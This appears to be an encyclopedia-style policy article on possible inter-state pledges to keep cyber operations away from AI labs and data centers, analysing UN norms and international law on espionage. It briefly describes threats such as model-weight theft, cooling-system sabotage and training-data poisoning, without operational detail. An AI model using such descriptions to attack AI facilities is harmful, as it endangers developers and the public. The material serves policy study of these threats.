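# Pledges to Keep Cyber Operations Away from AI Laboratories and Data Centers

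## AI facilities as targets of state hacking

A pledge to keep cyber operations away from AI facilities would be a promise between states not to hack the laboratories that develop advanced AI or the data centers that train or run it, including their networks and control systems. No known agreement between states contains such a promise. Governments already accuse one another of breaking into technology firms, time services and power grids. Foreign intelligence services would like to copy the secrets held at AI facilities, and foreign militaries might one day want to shut down the machinery there.

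### What a foreign service would want to copy

The most valuable thing in an AI facility is probably the files that hold a trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training until the model works well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training at hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model, one near the limit of what the technology can do. It warns that a rival who stole the weights could wipe out years of technological lead, or remove the model's safeguards and pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by an international group of experts, adds that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressure that now pushes developers towards caution.

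RAND (2024), an American research institute, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights, from simple trickery to a military takeover, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. One of the 38 is to find and exploit an existing flaw in the software around the model. RAND gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of succeeding at this, and the most capable states more than 80 percent. These figures are judgments of feasibility, not a count of thefts. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a developer could introduce within six to twelve months. They are meant to guard against organized cybercrime and insiders, rather than the most capable states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites unnamed sources who placed both companies at or just below that level in December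 2026.

Training methods are also worth stealing. Developers learn through expensive trial and error how to prepare data, set up training runs and fix runs that go wrong, and a rival with their notes can avoid many of the same mistakes. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. That case involved an employee rather than a break-in. Researchers at New America, a Washington think tank, say a successful cyberattack could also extract sensitive training data.

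A foreign intelligence service would also want plans and evidence of progress, such as test results for unreleased models, the schedule of the next training run, and internal emails about both. Outsiders can work out a good deal about the hardware. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, estimate the power use, water use and floor space of eleven large AI data centers in the United States and China. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, they estimate that the site Anthropic and Amazon share in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 751 megawatts. A rival government can infer from a site's power use roughly how much computing a developer has, but it needs an insider or an intrusion to learn what the developer's unreleased models can do.

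### What a foreign service could break

Besides its servers, a data center depends on simpler equipment for cooling, fire suppression and access control. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, warned that an attacker who compromised that equipment could "essentially shut down all those computers." Even a slight disruption can have long-term consequences for a model in training, according to the article.

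In April 2025 Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* described a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. The brothers claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. The public version of their study leaves out the method, so readers cannot check the claim. The brothers also repeated two stories they had heard from security officials and data center operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an American technology company's AI data center. In the other, attackers unsuccessfully targeted a component whose loss would have closed a similar site for months. Time did not name the company in either case.

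An attacker could also leave the machines running and corrupt the models they produce. The Maryland and Sandia researchers cite experiments on poisoning, which means planting corrupt examples in a model's training data. The number of bad examples needed stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size, which would make poisoning a form of sabotage that requires few resources.

States have already attacked data centers in war, though with drones rather than cyberattacks. Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), by researchers at Maryland and Sandia, describes it as plausible that rivals will come to target the data centers that serve each other's armed forces, and cites the lists of airfields and missile silos that both sides kept in the Cold War. One attraction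 of a cyberattack on cooling or power controls is that it leaves less evidence of who acted than a drone does.

### Three kinds of operation and one foothold

Cyber espionage means entering a computer system to read or copy information without changing how the system works. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system to be able to disrupt it later. Cyber sabotage means using access to damage, corrupt or shut down a system. The three can be hard to tell apart in a real network because they may all begin with the same kind of access.

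Suppose an intruder obtains the password of a technician who maintains the cooling at an AI data center. He reads the maintenance records and learns how much hardware the site has and when a large training run will start, which is espionage. He then creates a hidden account so that his government can disrupt the site if it ever wants to, which is pre-positioning. A year later, in a crisis, his government orders him to use the account to switch the cooling off. Before that order, the operator could have discovered the intrusion but not its purpose. Even the hidden account would have revealed little, since a spy who only wants to keep reading the records needs one as well.

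### The cybersecurity dilemma

Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, built a theory around this ambiguity. He started from the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations, in which one state's steps to protect itself frighten another, which responds in kind, although neither wanted a conflict. In the cyber version, an intrusion meant to gather information for defense looks to its victim like preparation for an attack.

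To do serious damage, an attacker usually has to get into the target system early, study it and sometimes test the code on a replica, so even a government that is only planning for contingencies must break in long before any conflict. Kello (2017), in a book review titled *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, cites the American operation Nitro Zeus as an example. While the Obama administration was trying to limit Iran's nuclear program by diplomacy, US hackers targeted the Fordo nuclear facility and entered Iran's financial, transport and air defense systems, in case the diplomacy failed.

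States also break into foreign networks to defend their own. Buchanan describes one case, drawing on documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. After a series of Chinese intrusions, NSA operators traced the hackers and got into five of the computers they worked from. There they found the source code of new hacking tools and lists of future targets, including biographies of White House officials. American network defenders could then prepare for attacks that had not yet happened.

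Any intrusion into an important network is threatening, whatever its purpose, because the intruder can use the same access for something else. Buchanan observes that the attacks that wiped computers at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the casino company Sands needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would. A government that finds an intruder therefore has to guess the intruder's purpose, and its guess will depend on how far it trusts the other state, how much the network matters to it, and how dangerous it thinks intrusions are in general.

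Kello also notes that rivals in the older dilemma had fairly reliable information about each other's weapons, for instance from satellites, even when they doubted each other's intentions. In cyberspace they often know neither the weapons nor the intentions, and an intrusion may be the only way to find out. The same seems true of unreleased AI models. A government that fears a rival's laboratory is building a model for cyberattacks has a defensive reason to break in and look. The rival then finds a foreign intelligence service inside a network that may also give access to the model weights and the cooling controls.

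One objection to Buchanan is that only the most sophisticated states could hack for defense, so the problem concerns very few states. He replies that the United States probably needs such intrusions less than others do, because it already collects so much traffic from the core of the internet. Kello criticizes Buchanan's book for looking almost entirely at states. In 1998, three teenagers broke into the US military's logistics systems, and Pentagon officials at first blamed Iraqi operators. A state that had promised not to hack could likewise be blamed for someone else's intrusion.

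### What Washington and Beijing accuse each other of

The United States and China each call the other the aggressor in cyberspace, and each rejects the other's account. Their charges remain accusations, and some are better supported than others.

Much of the published case about Chinese espionage against technology firms comes from CrowdStrike, an American company that sells protection against hackers. In June 2026 CrowdStrike attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in the technology sector to groups linked to China, which it said were seeking AI capabilities that China could not build fast enough itself. The findings cover hardware, semiconductors, software and IT services from April 2025 to March 2026, and CrowdStrike named none of the target companies, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερς συνιστούν τη μεγαλύτερη απειλή κατασκοπείας για τις εταιρείες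 τεχνολογίας*. The figure does not show how many intrusions hit AI laboratories. CrowdStrike also attributed 47 percent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions into the sector to one North Korean group. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they must rest on different counts. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the findings as a smear.

American officials have also complained about distillation, in which a developer puts masses of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The White House accused China-based entities of doing this on an industrial scale in April 2026. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the same accusation against six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called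 the claims unfounded (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Distillation may cost American companies a good deal, but it does not require anyone to enter their networks, so a promise not to hack would not cover it.

The victims the US government has named in alleged break-ins are mostly public bodies. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the domains of two platforms that it says a hacking group ran for customers including China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. Outlook India's *China Rejects US ‘State-Sponsored Hacking’ Charge, Accuses Washington Of Double Standards* lists NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the victims, and no AI company. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* describes a December 2026 New York Times report on intrusions into government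 agencies, in which US officials suspect China-linked hackers of using an AI tool named Artex.

China's most prominent accusation concerns the National Time Service Center, which sets the country's standard time and supplies it to communications, finance, power, transport and defense. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security alleged that the NSA had stolen data from the phones of the center's staff in 2022 through flaws in a foreign brand's messaging service. It also alleged that in 2023 and 2024 the NSA used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" against the center's networks and tried to get into a key timing system. The ministry claimed to have evidence but included none in its post, and the US embassy responded by raising Chinese hacking, according to Castanet's *China accuses US of cyberattack on national time center*.

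Later Chinese accounts put more emphasis on sabotage. In *Toward a fair and secure global cyberspace* (2025), Xiao and Cao, two scholars at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the NSA had also aimed to plant code that would paralyze critical systems. By August 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian was describing the affair as pre-positioning for large-scale sabotage, in remarks published in Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). Whatever the NSA did, Chinese speakers have described the same episode as theft, pre-positioning and planned destruction, much as Buchanan's theory would predict.

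The other Chinese complaint involves AI companies directly. Early in 2026 several unnamed people told reporters that the US Department of War was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and other sensitive networks, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*. *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokeswoman, said on March 2 that China had conveyed its concerns through several channels. She also accused the United States of pre-positioning itself in Chinese infrastructure since before the development of AI, and of making technology companies serve its military and geopolitical aims. The talks may have come to nothing. But if Beijing believes that American AI companies help prepare cyberattacks,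 it has a defensive reason to spy on them, and it will not readily accept that their laboratories are civilian.

None of these accusations, from either government, names an AI laboratory or AI data center that the other state's hackers entered.

### Norms, treaties, pledges and confidence-building measures

States can restrain the hacking of AI facilities in several ways, which differ in how firmly they bind. A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave that is politically but not legally binding. The best-known norms for cyberspace are the eleven that a United Nations expert group set out in 2015. A state that ignores a norm may face protests and lose standing, but doing so does not by itself break the law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law, and it can include inspections or a procedure for disputes.

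A restraint pledge is a state's promise not to carry out a defined kind of cyber operation against defined targets. For example, a state could promise not to sabotage the data centers on a list, or make the much more demanding promise not to enter their networks at all. Two leaders can put a pledge into a joint statement, which is politically binding, or their governments can write it into a treaty.

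A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as exchanging contacts or notices, that lowers the risk that distrustful states will misread each other. It need not forbid any kind of operation. One example is an incident channel, a standing line through which governments warn or question each other about a serious event. Washington announced such a channel with China for AI in 2026. If two states had exchanged pledges about AI facilities and one then found an intruder, the pledge would give it grounds for complaint, and it could use the channel to ask questions before deciding what the intrusion meant.

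The value of such a pledge depends on whether a victim could prove a breach and whether states would keep their promise. To prove a breach, the victim would have to find the intruder, establish which government sent him, and show enough of the evidence to convince others. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but code has almost no mass, which Kello gives as one reason verification is so hard in cyberspace. A state might also break its promise, because a rival's progress in AI is among the things it most wants to know and hacking is one of the few ways to find out.

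## UN norms on critical infrastructure and whether they cover AI facilities

No norm agreed by states at the United Nations mentions AI facilities. Several norms protect critical infrastructure, meaning the systems a state judges essential to its society. Whether they protect an AI facility depends on the work it does, what the intruder does to it, and how its government has classified it.

The norms come from the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which experts from twenty states, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Israel, adopted by consensus. The General Assembly later called on all member states to be guided by the report. In 2021 a report by another UN expert group added advice on how to put each norm into practice. The norms are voluntary, and both groups wrote that they do not forbid anything that international law otherwise allows.

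### Territory, protection and requests for help

Norm (c) of the eleven UN norms says that a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts, meaning acts that breach a state's obligations under international law. If hackers attacked a data center in Norway through servers in Brazil, then under the 2021 United Nations report, Norway should notify Brazil, and Brazil should acknowledge the notice and take reasonable steps, within its means, to stop the activity. Brazil would not have to monitor all the traffic on its networks, and the notice would not make it responsible for the attack. Norm (c) offers less protection against the theft of model weights, because governments dispute whether spying is internationally wrongful.

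Norms (g) and (h) apply only to critical infrastructure. Under (g), each state should protect its own. Under (h), a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to appropriate requests to act against such an attack from its own territory. The 2021 experts suggested standard forms for these requests and did not expect the helping state to guarantee a result. If China classed an AI data center as critical, it could ask the United States under norm (h) to act against an attack launched from American servers. Without that classification, the request would have no clear basis in the norm.

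### Norm (f), phrase by phrase

Under norm (f), a state should not carry out or knowingly support certain cyber operations. The norm covers only an operation that breaches the state's duties under international law and either "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise hinders it from providing "services to the public". The United States had wanted this norm, along with (h) and (k), according to *The 2015 GGE Report*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations.

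The phrase "contrary to its obligations under international law" means that norm (f) covers only operations that are already unlawful. States agreed in the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) that a cyber operation short of force may still violate another state's sovereignty or the ban on intervening in its affairs, depending on the circumstances. But Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, found that governments still disagree about how sovereignty and non-intervention apply in practice. A government with a narrow view of sovereignty can therefore conclude that disabling a foreign data center for a day is lawful and so does not breach the norm.

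People often drop this phrase when they cite the norm. The 2015 UN expert report omits it from its opening summary, along with the words about services to the public. Ukraine's delegate also left it out in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting of the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security. Without the phrase, norm (f) sounds like a flat ban on attacking critical infrastructure, which is more than states promised.

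The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. If a spy accidentally crashes the cooling controls while copying maintenance records, the victim may be unable to distinguish this from sabotage.

The word "damages" matters more for AI facilities. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place and the machines running, so norm (f) does not cover the theft. It also does not clearly cover pre-positioning, because a hidden account in a cooling system impairs nothing until someone uses it. Under norm (i), another of the eleven, states should seek to prevent "harmful hidden functions" in technology products. That could apply to a back door built into a data center's equipment, but hardly to an account that an intruder creates later. Poisoned training data is harder to classify because the data center works normally but produces a corrupted model, and neither expert group considered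 whether a model or its training data counts as part of the infrastructure.

The phrase about services to the public can be read in two ways. If it qualifies only the impairing of operations, a state should not damage critical infrastructure of any kind, whoever it serves. If it qualifies the whole norm, the norm does not protect a data center that works only for its owner. The 2021 United Nations report gives some support to each reading. It broadly describes critical infrastructure as the backbone of a society's "vital functions, services and activities", but its examples are sectors that provide essential services to the public.

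### Who decides what is critical

Each state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical. The 2021 United Nations report lists energy, water, health care, education, finance, transport, telecommunications, elections and the technical systems on which the whole internet depends as examples. It does not mention data centers or AI, but it adds that states may class other infrastructure as critical and that leaving a sector off the list does not condone attacks on it. A government could therefore class its AI laboratories as critical without anyone else's approval.

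Other governments might not know that a state had designated its AI facilities as critical infrastructure. In 2015, UN experts recommended only that states share, if they wish, which categories of infrastructure they consider critical. A state that keeps its list secret cannot easily object that a foreign intelligence service failed to respect it.

The United Kingdom designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. An AI laboratory that rents its computing elsewhere gains nothing directly from that designation. The appendix to *Political Declaration Between EU Member States, the United States of America*, a fictional agreement that Valentin Weber drafted in 2023 for the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), compares the critical sectors of China, the United States and the European Union. It lists sixteen for the United States and eleven for the EU. Weber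 counts eight for China, although his list has nine entries, the last a catch-all for "critical information systems".

As of September 2023, none of the American, EU and Chinese lists of critical infrastructure named AI laboratories or gave data centers their own sector. On the American list, both fit most naturally under information technology. The EU has a digital infrastructure sector, which includes providers of data center and cloud services under its 2022 directive on critical entities. China lists public telecommunications and information services. A large data center that sells computing to others could fall under any of the three lists, but a laboratory would have to make a case for being included.

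Some countries define critical infrastructure by the effects of losing it. South Africa's delegate said in July 2026 that under her country's 2019 law, infrastructure is critical if the economy, national security, public safety or essential public services depend on it. A very large AI cluster might qualify through its importance to the economy alone. Canada's new cybersecurity law is narrower. It puts duties on designated operators in finance, telecommunications and energy, so it probably would not cover an AI developer.

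### Four facilities

A cloud data center that also runs hospital record systems has the best claim to protection. The 2021 experts singled out health care because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and shutting down such a site would impair a public service even if the attacker only wanted to stop an AI training run there. The 2025 United Nations report also lists data centers and cloud computing among the systems that states consider increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity "which may have widespread consequences". This expresses concern but does not make every data center critical infrastructure. Norm (f) would not cover an intruder who copied the model weights and left the hospitals' systems running.

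A cluster that only trains models serves no patients, passengers or bank customers. If its government has not classed it as critical, norms (f), (g) and (h) do not apply. If the government has, destroying the cooling plant would breach norm (f) on the broader reading of "services to the public", but slowing a training run or making it fail would not, because no member of the public loses a service. Millions of people may later use the finished model, but the same is true of what many factories make, and few people would call all those factories critical.

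A laboratory's office network holds its emails and test results, and may give intruders a route to the model weights. The main threat to this network is espionage, which norm (f) does not cover. If a foreign state wiped the laboratory's computers, as attackers did at Sony, the laboratory's government might argue that the attack violated its sovereignty. Norm (f) would strengthen that argument only if the government had already classed the laboratory as critical infrastructure.

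The last of the four is a cluster that trains or runs models under a military contract. According to DGAP, the United States lists its defense industrial base as a critical sector, and China lists its national defense science and technology industry. A military cluster may therefore be on the American or Chinese list when a purely commercial training cluster is not. The phrase about services to the public is again harder to apply, since the cluster's customer is the armed forces. The cluster would also be the most likely of the four to lose protection in a war.

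### Norm (k), a class of targets already off-limits

Of the eleven norms, norm (k) comes closest to a pledge about AI facilities. It protects emergency response teams, the specialists who handle serious cyber incidents for a country or a sector. Under the 2015 United Nations report, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity to harm the information systems of another state's authorized teams. Unlike norm (f), norm (k) has no qualifications about international law, intention or services to the public. The experts also defined these teams by their job, so the norm applies whether or not a government has put its team on a list, although many governments have.

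In return, a state should not use its own teams for "malicious international activity". In 2021 the experts suggested that states could publicly declare that they will not.

States could write a norm for AI laboratories modeled on norm (k), which covers emergency response teams. They would agree not to harm authorized laboratories and to keep their own laboratories out of offensive operations. The second promise would be hard to make because a response team's work is mostly defensive, whereas an AI model can find flaws for defenders or attackers. Beijing already objects to reports that the US Department of War has discussed reconnaissance of Chinese networks with American AI companies. China also benefits when an American response team stops malware before it spreads abroad, but it gains little from the success of an American AI laboratory. It may have some interest in protecting that laboratory's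 security team, since criminals who stole the model's weights could use the model against Chinese targets too. A norm that protected only the security teams of AI laboratories would require less of both governments and would be a small extension of norm (k).

A pledge that closely copied norm (k) would still leave a gap, because the norm covers "harm" to an emergency response team's systems, and it is unclear whether secretly reading the team's files counts as harm.

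### What changes in war

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs attacks on data centers during an armed conflict. In their 2021 report, United Nations experts confirmed that this law applies only in armed conflict and recalled its principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. They also recognized that states needed to study further how and when those principles apply to cyber operations.

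Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions provides the usual definition of a military objective, which is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A commercial data center is a civilian object until its use, purpose, nature or location meets that test. A cluster that processes drone footage for an army easily meets it, while one that handles the army's payroll probably does not. If a data center that meets the test also serves hospitals, the principle of proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to patients against the military advantage.

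Norm (f) forbids only acts that already violate international law, so it adds little protection for AI facilities. For example, a lawful wartime attack on a data center does not breach it.

When Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with drones in March 2026, the legality of the strikes depended largely on who was using the sites. If forces fighting Iran relied on them, Iran could call them military objectives, though it would still have had to consider the civilian customers. According to the United Nations transcript, the International Committee of the Red Cross told governments in July 2026 that technology companies supply much the same infrastructure to civilians and to warring parties, which puts it at risk and can affect the civilians who depend on it. The Red Cross added that a cyber operation can disable civilian services without any physical damage.

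Pakistan's delegate wanted to go further than present law. He called for clear commitments to keep critical infrastructure, especially health care, energy and water, strictly off-limits in peace and in war.

### The "war test"

The main text of DGAP's fictional declaration, whose imagined signatories are the United States, China and the EU member states, offers another way to choose what to protect. Weber started from the view that all critical infrastructure should be off-limits to cyberattack, then used what he called a "war test" to decide which systems most deserve protection. He asked which systems a state would go for first if it attacked another state, and concluded that they were early warning satellites, nuclear command and control systems, and electrical grids.

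For those three, the signatories would give up much more than they do under norm (f). They would not disrupt the systems in peacetime, including any parts that lie abroad. They would also not spy on them or plant logic bombs, which are malware left in a system for possible use in a future war. To justify the ban on spying, Weber cited Canopy Wing, an alleged American Cold War research project to exploit a weakness in Soviet command communications. He argued that if it had worked and Moscow had known, either side might have acted too early in a crisis.

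By his reasoning, no AI facility belonged among the top three in 2023. A commercial training cluster might still be more likely to qualify under the war test than under norm (f), because the test depends on what an attacker would want to hit, not on who receives a service. Iran's choice of targets is some evidence that data centers have moved up the list. A ban on attacking the power grid would also indirectly protect the AI data centers that rely on it.

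The comparison with nuclear systems is less convincing. Spying on nuclear command and control is dangerous because the victim may fear losing its weapons within minutes and act first. The theft of a model could erase a developer's lead, but it gives the victim no comparable reason to strike immediately. Sabotage during a crisis is closer to the nuclear case, especially if armed forces by then depend on the model. A war test therefore supports a ban on sabotaging AI facilities better than a ban on spying on them. It also selects the targets that states most want to reach, where a promise is likely to be hardest to keep. No government has adopted the draft.

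### The permanent forum in New York

Between 2004 and 2021 the UN convened six expert groups on cyber security, four of which agreed on substantive reports. The first of two working groups open to all member states overlapped with the sixth expert group, and both finished in 2021. The second finished in July 2025 with the final report already mentioned. In that report, states repeated norms (c), (f), (g) and (h), and stressed the need to secure AI systems "as well as the data used to train AI models". They raised this concern in the chapter on threats and did not turn it into a norm.

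They also agreed to set up the Global Mechanism, the permanent forum where Ukraine, South Africa and the Red Cross spoke in July 2026. It is to meet for two weeks a year, one for the full membership and one for two thematic groups, on specific security challenges and on capacity-building. A conference will review how it works every five years. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, scheduled the first meeting of the thematic groups for December 7 to 11, 2026.

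The UN Global Mechanism on ICT security started slowly. Its organizational session in March 2026 ended without agreement even on the agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. Delegates adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 in July, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* (2026). Decisions need consensus, so any state can block a new norm. States also blocked 50 of the 92 companies, institutes and other organizations that applied to take part. A single state could exclude an applicant without giving a reason. These exclusions matter for AI facilities because private companies own most of them and know best how attackers get in.

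### Accusations, and two conclusions from them

At the July session, several governments accused others of breaching the norms. Ukraine's delegate said that Russian cyberattacks had hit energy, telecommunications, public administration and transport, and were meant to amplify the effects of missile and drone strikes on civilians. She also cited norm (c), alleging that ransomware gangs operate from Russia in a permissive environment. Romania recalled that on July 13 it had joined other EU states and allies in condemning attacks by groups under Russian control. Iran accused the United States and Israel of combining military attacks with cyber operations against its critical infrastructure and essential civilian services. None of these accusations concerned an AI facility, and the UN transcript contains no evidence that outsiders could use to check them.

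Ukraine argued that the existing norms are sound and that Russia ignores them, as it ignores the UN Charter, which is binding. Iran argued that the attacks revealed gaps that states should fill with additional voluntary norms. The EU, the Pacific island states, South Korea and Botswana broadly agreed with Ukraine that states should focus on applying the eleven existing norms. Cuba wanted a binding treaty with permanent monitoring, and Russia also pressed for binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Brazil and Thailand were open to both applying existing norms and developing new ones, which states had agreed in 2025 could proceed in parallel. The dispute is old, and Dominioni and Persi Paoli concluded that it limited what the working group could achieve.

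The most relevant proposal for AI facilities came from China. Its delegate asked for new norms on AI and cyber security, on data security and on critical infrastructure. Under the last, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, or damage or steal key data from it. China has its own reason to want theft included, since it alleges that American spies stole data from the center that keeps its standard time, which norm (f) would hardly cover. The proposed norm could in principle also protect an American AI laboratory, if Washington had classed it as critical. The United States accuses Chinese hackers of extensive theft and would probably doubt that Beijing meant to keep such a promise.

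Vanuatu's delegate invited states to affirm, in their statements and conduct, that the country's natural disaster warning systems fall under the existing norms on critical infrastructure, which would need no new text. A government that wanted the same for its AI data centers could class them as critical infrastructure, announce this at the Global Mechanism and ask other states to agree. Unless those states went further than norm (f), they would be promising not to damage the data centers but would remain free to spy on them as far as international law allows.

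## What an off-limits pledge would forbid

Norm (f), the UN norm on damaging critical infrastructure, does not cover spying on AI facilities. Two governments that wanted to go further would first have to agree on which acts to forbid. They could start by promising not to damage or corrupt AI facilities, then add promises not to pre-position in them for a later attack, not to steal model weights or trade secrets, and finally not to enter their networks at all.

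### Four pledges, from narrow to wide

Under a no-damage pledge, a state would not damage or shut down an AI facility, or corrupt the models and training data inside it. Its spies could still read a laboratory's email, copy its model weights and create a hidden account in the cooling control system for later use. Intelligence services would give up almost nothing, so this would be the easiest pledge to sign. The state with the most expensive facilities would gain most from it. A state that had fallen behind in AI might refuse if it counted on the threat of sabotage to hold its rival back.

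A no-pre-positioning pledge would add a promise not to gain or keep hidden access in order to disrupt a facility later. It would still allow spies to read and steal data, and to keep hidden access for that purpose. Both sides would benefit in a crisis, because neither would have to worry that the other could suddenly shut down its data centers. Military planners would lose the most, because a state that complied would give up much of its ability to disable a data center by hacking, even in a war where the attack would be lawful.

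The negotiators would also have to decide what counts as part of the facility. An intruder in the regional power grid can cut power to a data center without entering its network. In *Cyber Redlines and China*, an opinion article for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Vish (2026) writes that Chinese military hackers known as Volt Typhoon are pre-positioning in American power grids, water plants and transport systems. A pledge that covered only the data centers' own networks would not forbid that kind of access.

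A no-theft pledge would add a promise not to copy model weights or trade secrets, such as training code. A state could still enter a laboratory's network to learn how capable an unreleased model is, as long as it did not copy the model. Distillation, which needs no break-in, would also be allowed. The pledge would favor the state with the better models, at present probably the United States. The state trying to catch up would lose a cheap way to do so and would presumably want something in return.

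Negotiators could not simply reuse the wording of earlier promises about theft. In 2015 the G20 countries agreed that no country should steal intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", and the United States and China had made each other a similar promise that September. A state that copied a model for its army could say it had no such intent, so a no-theft pledge would have to ban copying for any purpose. It would also need a list of protected files, because it is unclear which of an AI laboratory's files count as trade secrets. A single test report on an unreleased model might show a spy both how good the model is and how its developers trained it.

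Under a no-entry pledge, a state would not enter an AI facility's networks without permission for any reason. It could still photograph sites by satellite, estimate their computing from their power use, query publicly available models and talk to a disgruntled employee. The victim of a breach would need to show only that the other state had been inside, not why. This would remove, at least from the pledge's text, the ambiguity about an intruder's purpose that Buchanan calls the cybersecurity dilemma. Both sides would lose intelligence, and the side that relies more on hacking to follow the other's AI would lose more. A government that suspected a foreign laboratory of building hacking tools would have to stop looking inside its networks, though it could still break into the computers of the hackers who used those tools.

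### Spying in peacetime and international law

How much a state would give up by signing depends partly on what it thinks the law already forbids. Lawyers often start from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a nonbinding analysis of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. According to *Tallinn Manual*, a page by CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated center that led the drafting, nineteen legal experts wrote the manual, which was published in 2017.

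Under Rule 32 of the manual, cyber espionage by a state in peacetime "does not per se violate international law", though the method used may. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from a German think tank, repeats one of the manual's examples of an unlawful method. If an agent travels to another country and uses a USB stick to put malware on a computer there, the agent's state has violated that country's sovereignty. The experts agreed that one unlawful aspect makes the whole spying operation unlawful. A spy who copied model weights from abroad and then wrecked the cooling equipment could not defend the damage as a side effect of lawful espionage. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, an entry in an online reference work, adds that a minority of the experts disagreed, believing that espionage excuses some operations that would otherwise be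 illegal.

The United States takes a view similar to the manual's. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, argued that no treaty forbids espionage, that states have often practiced it, and that many have stayed publicly silent about known intrusions into foreign networks. He concluded that international law contains no general ban. In 2021 the US government told the United Nations that a remote operation on computers in another state is not unlawful in itself, most clearly when it has little or no effect there.

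The African Union, which has 55 member states, rejected this reasoning in January 2024. Its position, reproduced in Cyber Law Toolkit's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, is that any unauthorized access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful, however little harm it does. The African Union argued that a rule tolerating harmless intrusions would in practice serve the most powerful states, a concern that would matter to any state with weak cyber forces. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) supports this "pure" view of sovereignty and contrasts it with the "relative" one in the manual.

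Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, makes the fullest legal case for the African Union's side. He argues that copying data from a foreign server is an exercise of state power on foreign territory, which international courts have treated as forbidden since 1927 unless some rule permits it. The prohibition applies whether or not the act causes harm. When a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, American officials called it a violation of sovereignty without claiming that it had damaged anything. Defenders of cyber espionage would therefore have to show that states have created an exception for it, and Terry thinks states have not.

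Ney and Terry disagree mainly about whether states' words or their behavior should count for more. Ney relied on behavior, since states spy and, in many cases, keep quiet about known intrusions. Terry relies on official statements, including those of France and Iran, which explicitly reject any minimum threshold of harm. He also cites China and Russia as support, because they objected to a clause in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime that sometimes allows one state to access data in another without the other state's consent. Those objections are weak evidence, because a government can object to foreign police reading data on its territory and still think that its own spies act lawfully. Terry himself calls both states well known for massive cyber espionage.

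Other governments fall in between. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Brazil (2021)*, Brazil considers intercepting another state's telecommunications a violation of that state's sovereignty. Costa Rica holds that espionage breaches sovereignty in some circumstances, partly because malware that has entered a system remains a "latent threat" to it. According to Temple Law School's *A Victim's Perspective on International Law in Cyberspace*, Germany, Japan, Poland and Israel declined to make that link expressly. Most governments have not published a legal position. ComplexDiscovery's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook Guiding Nation States* counts 33 states, plus the African Union and the European Union, that had done so as of 2025.

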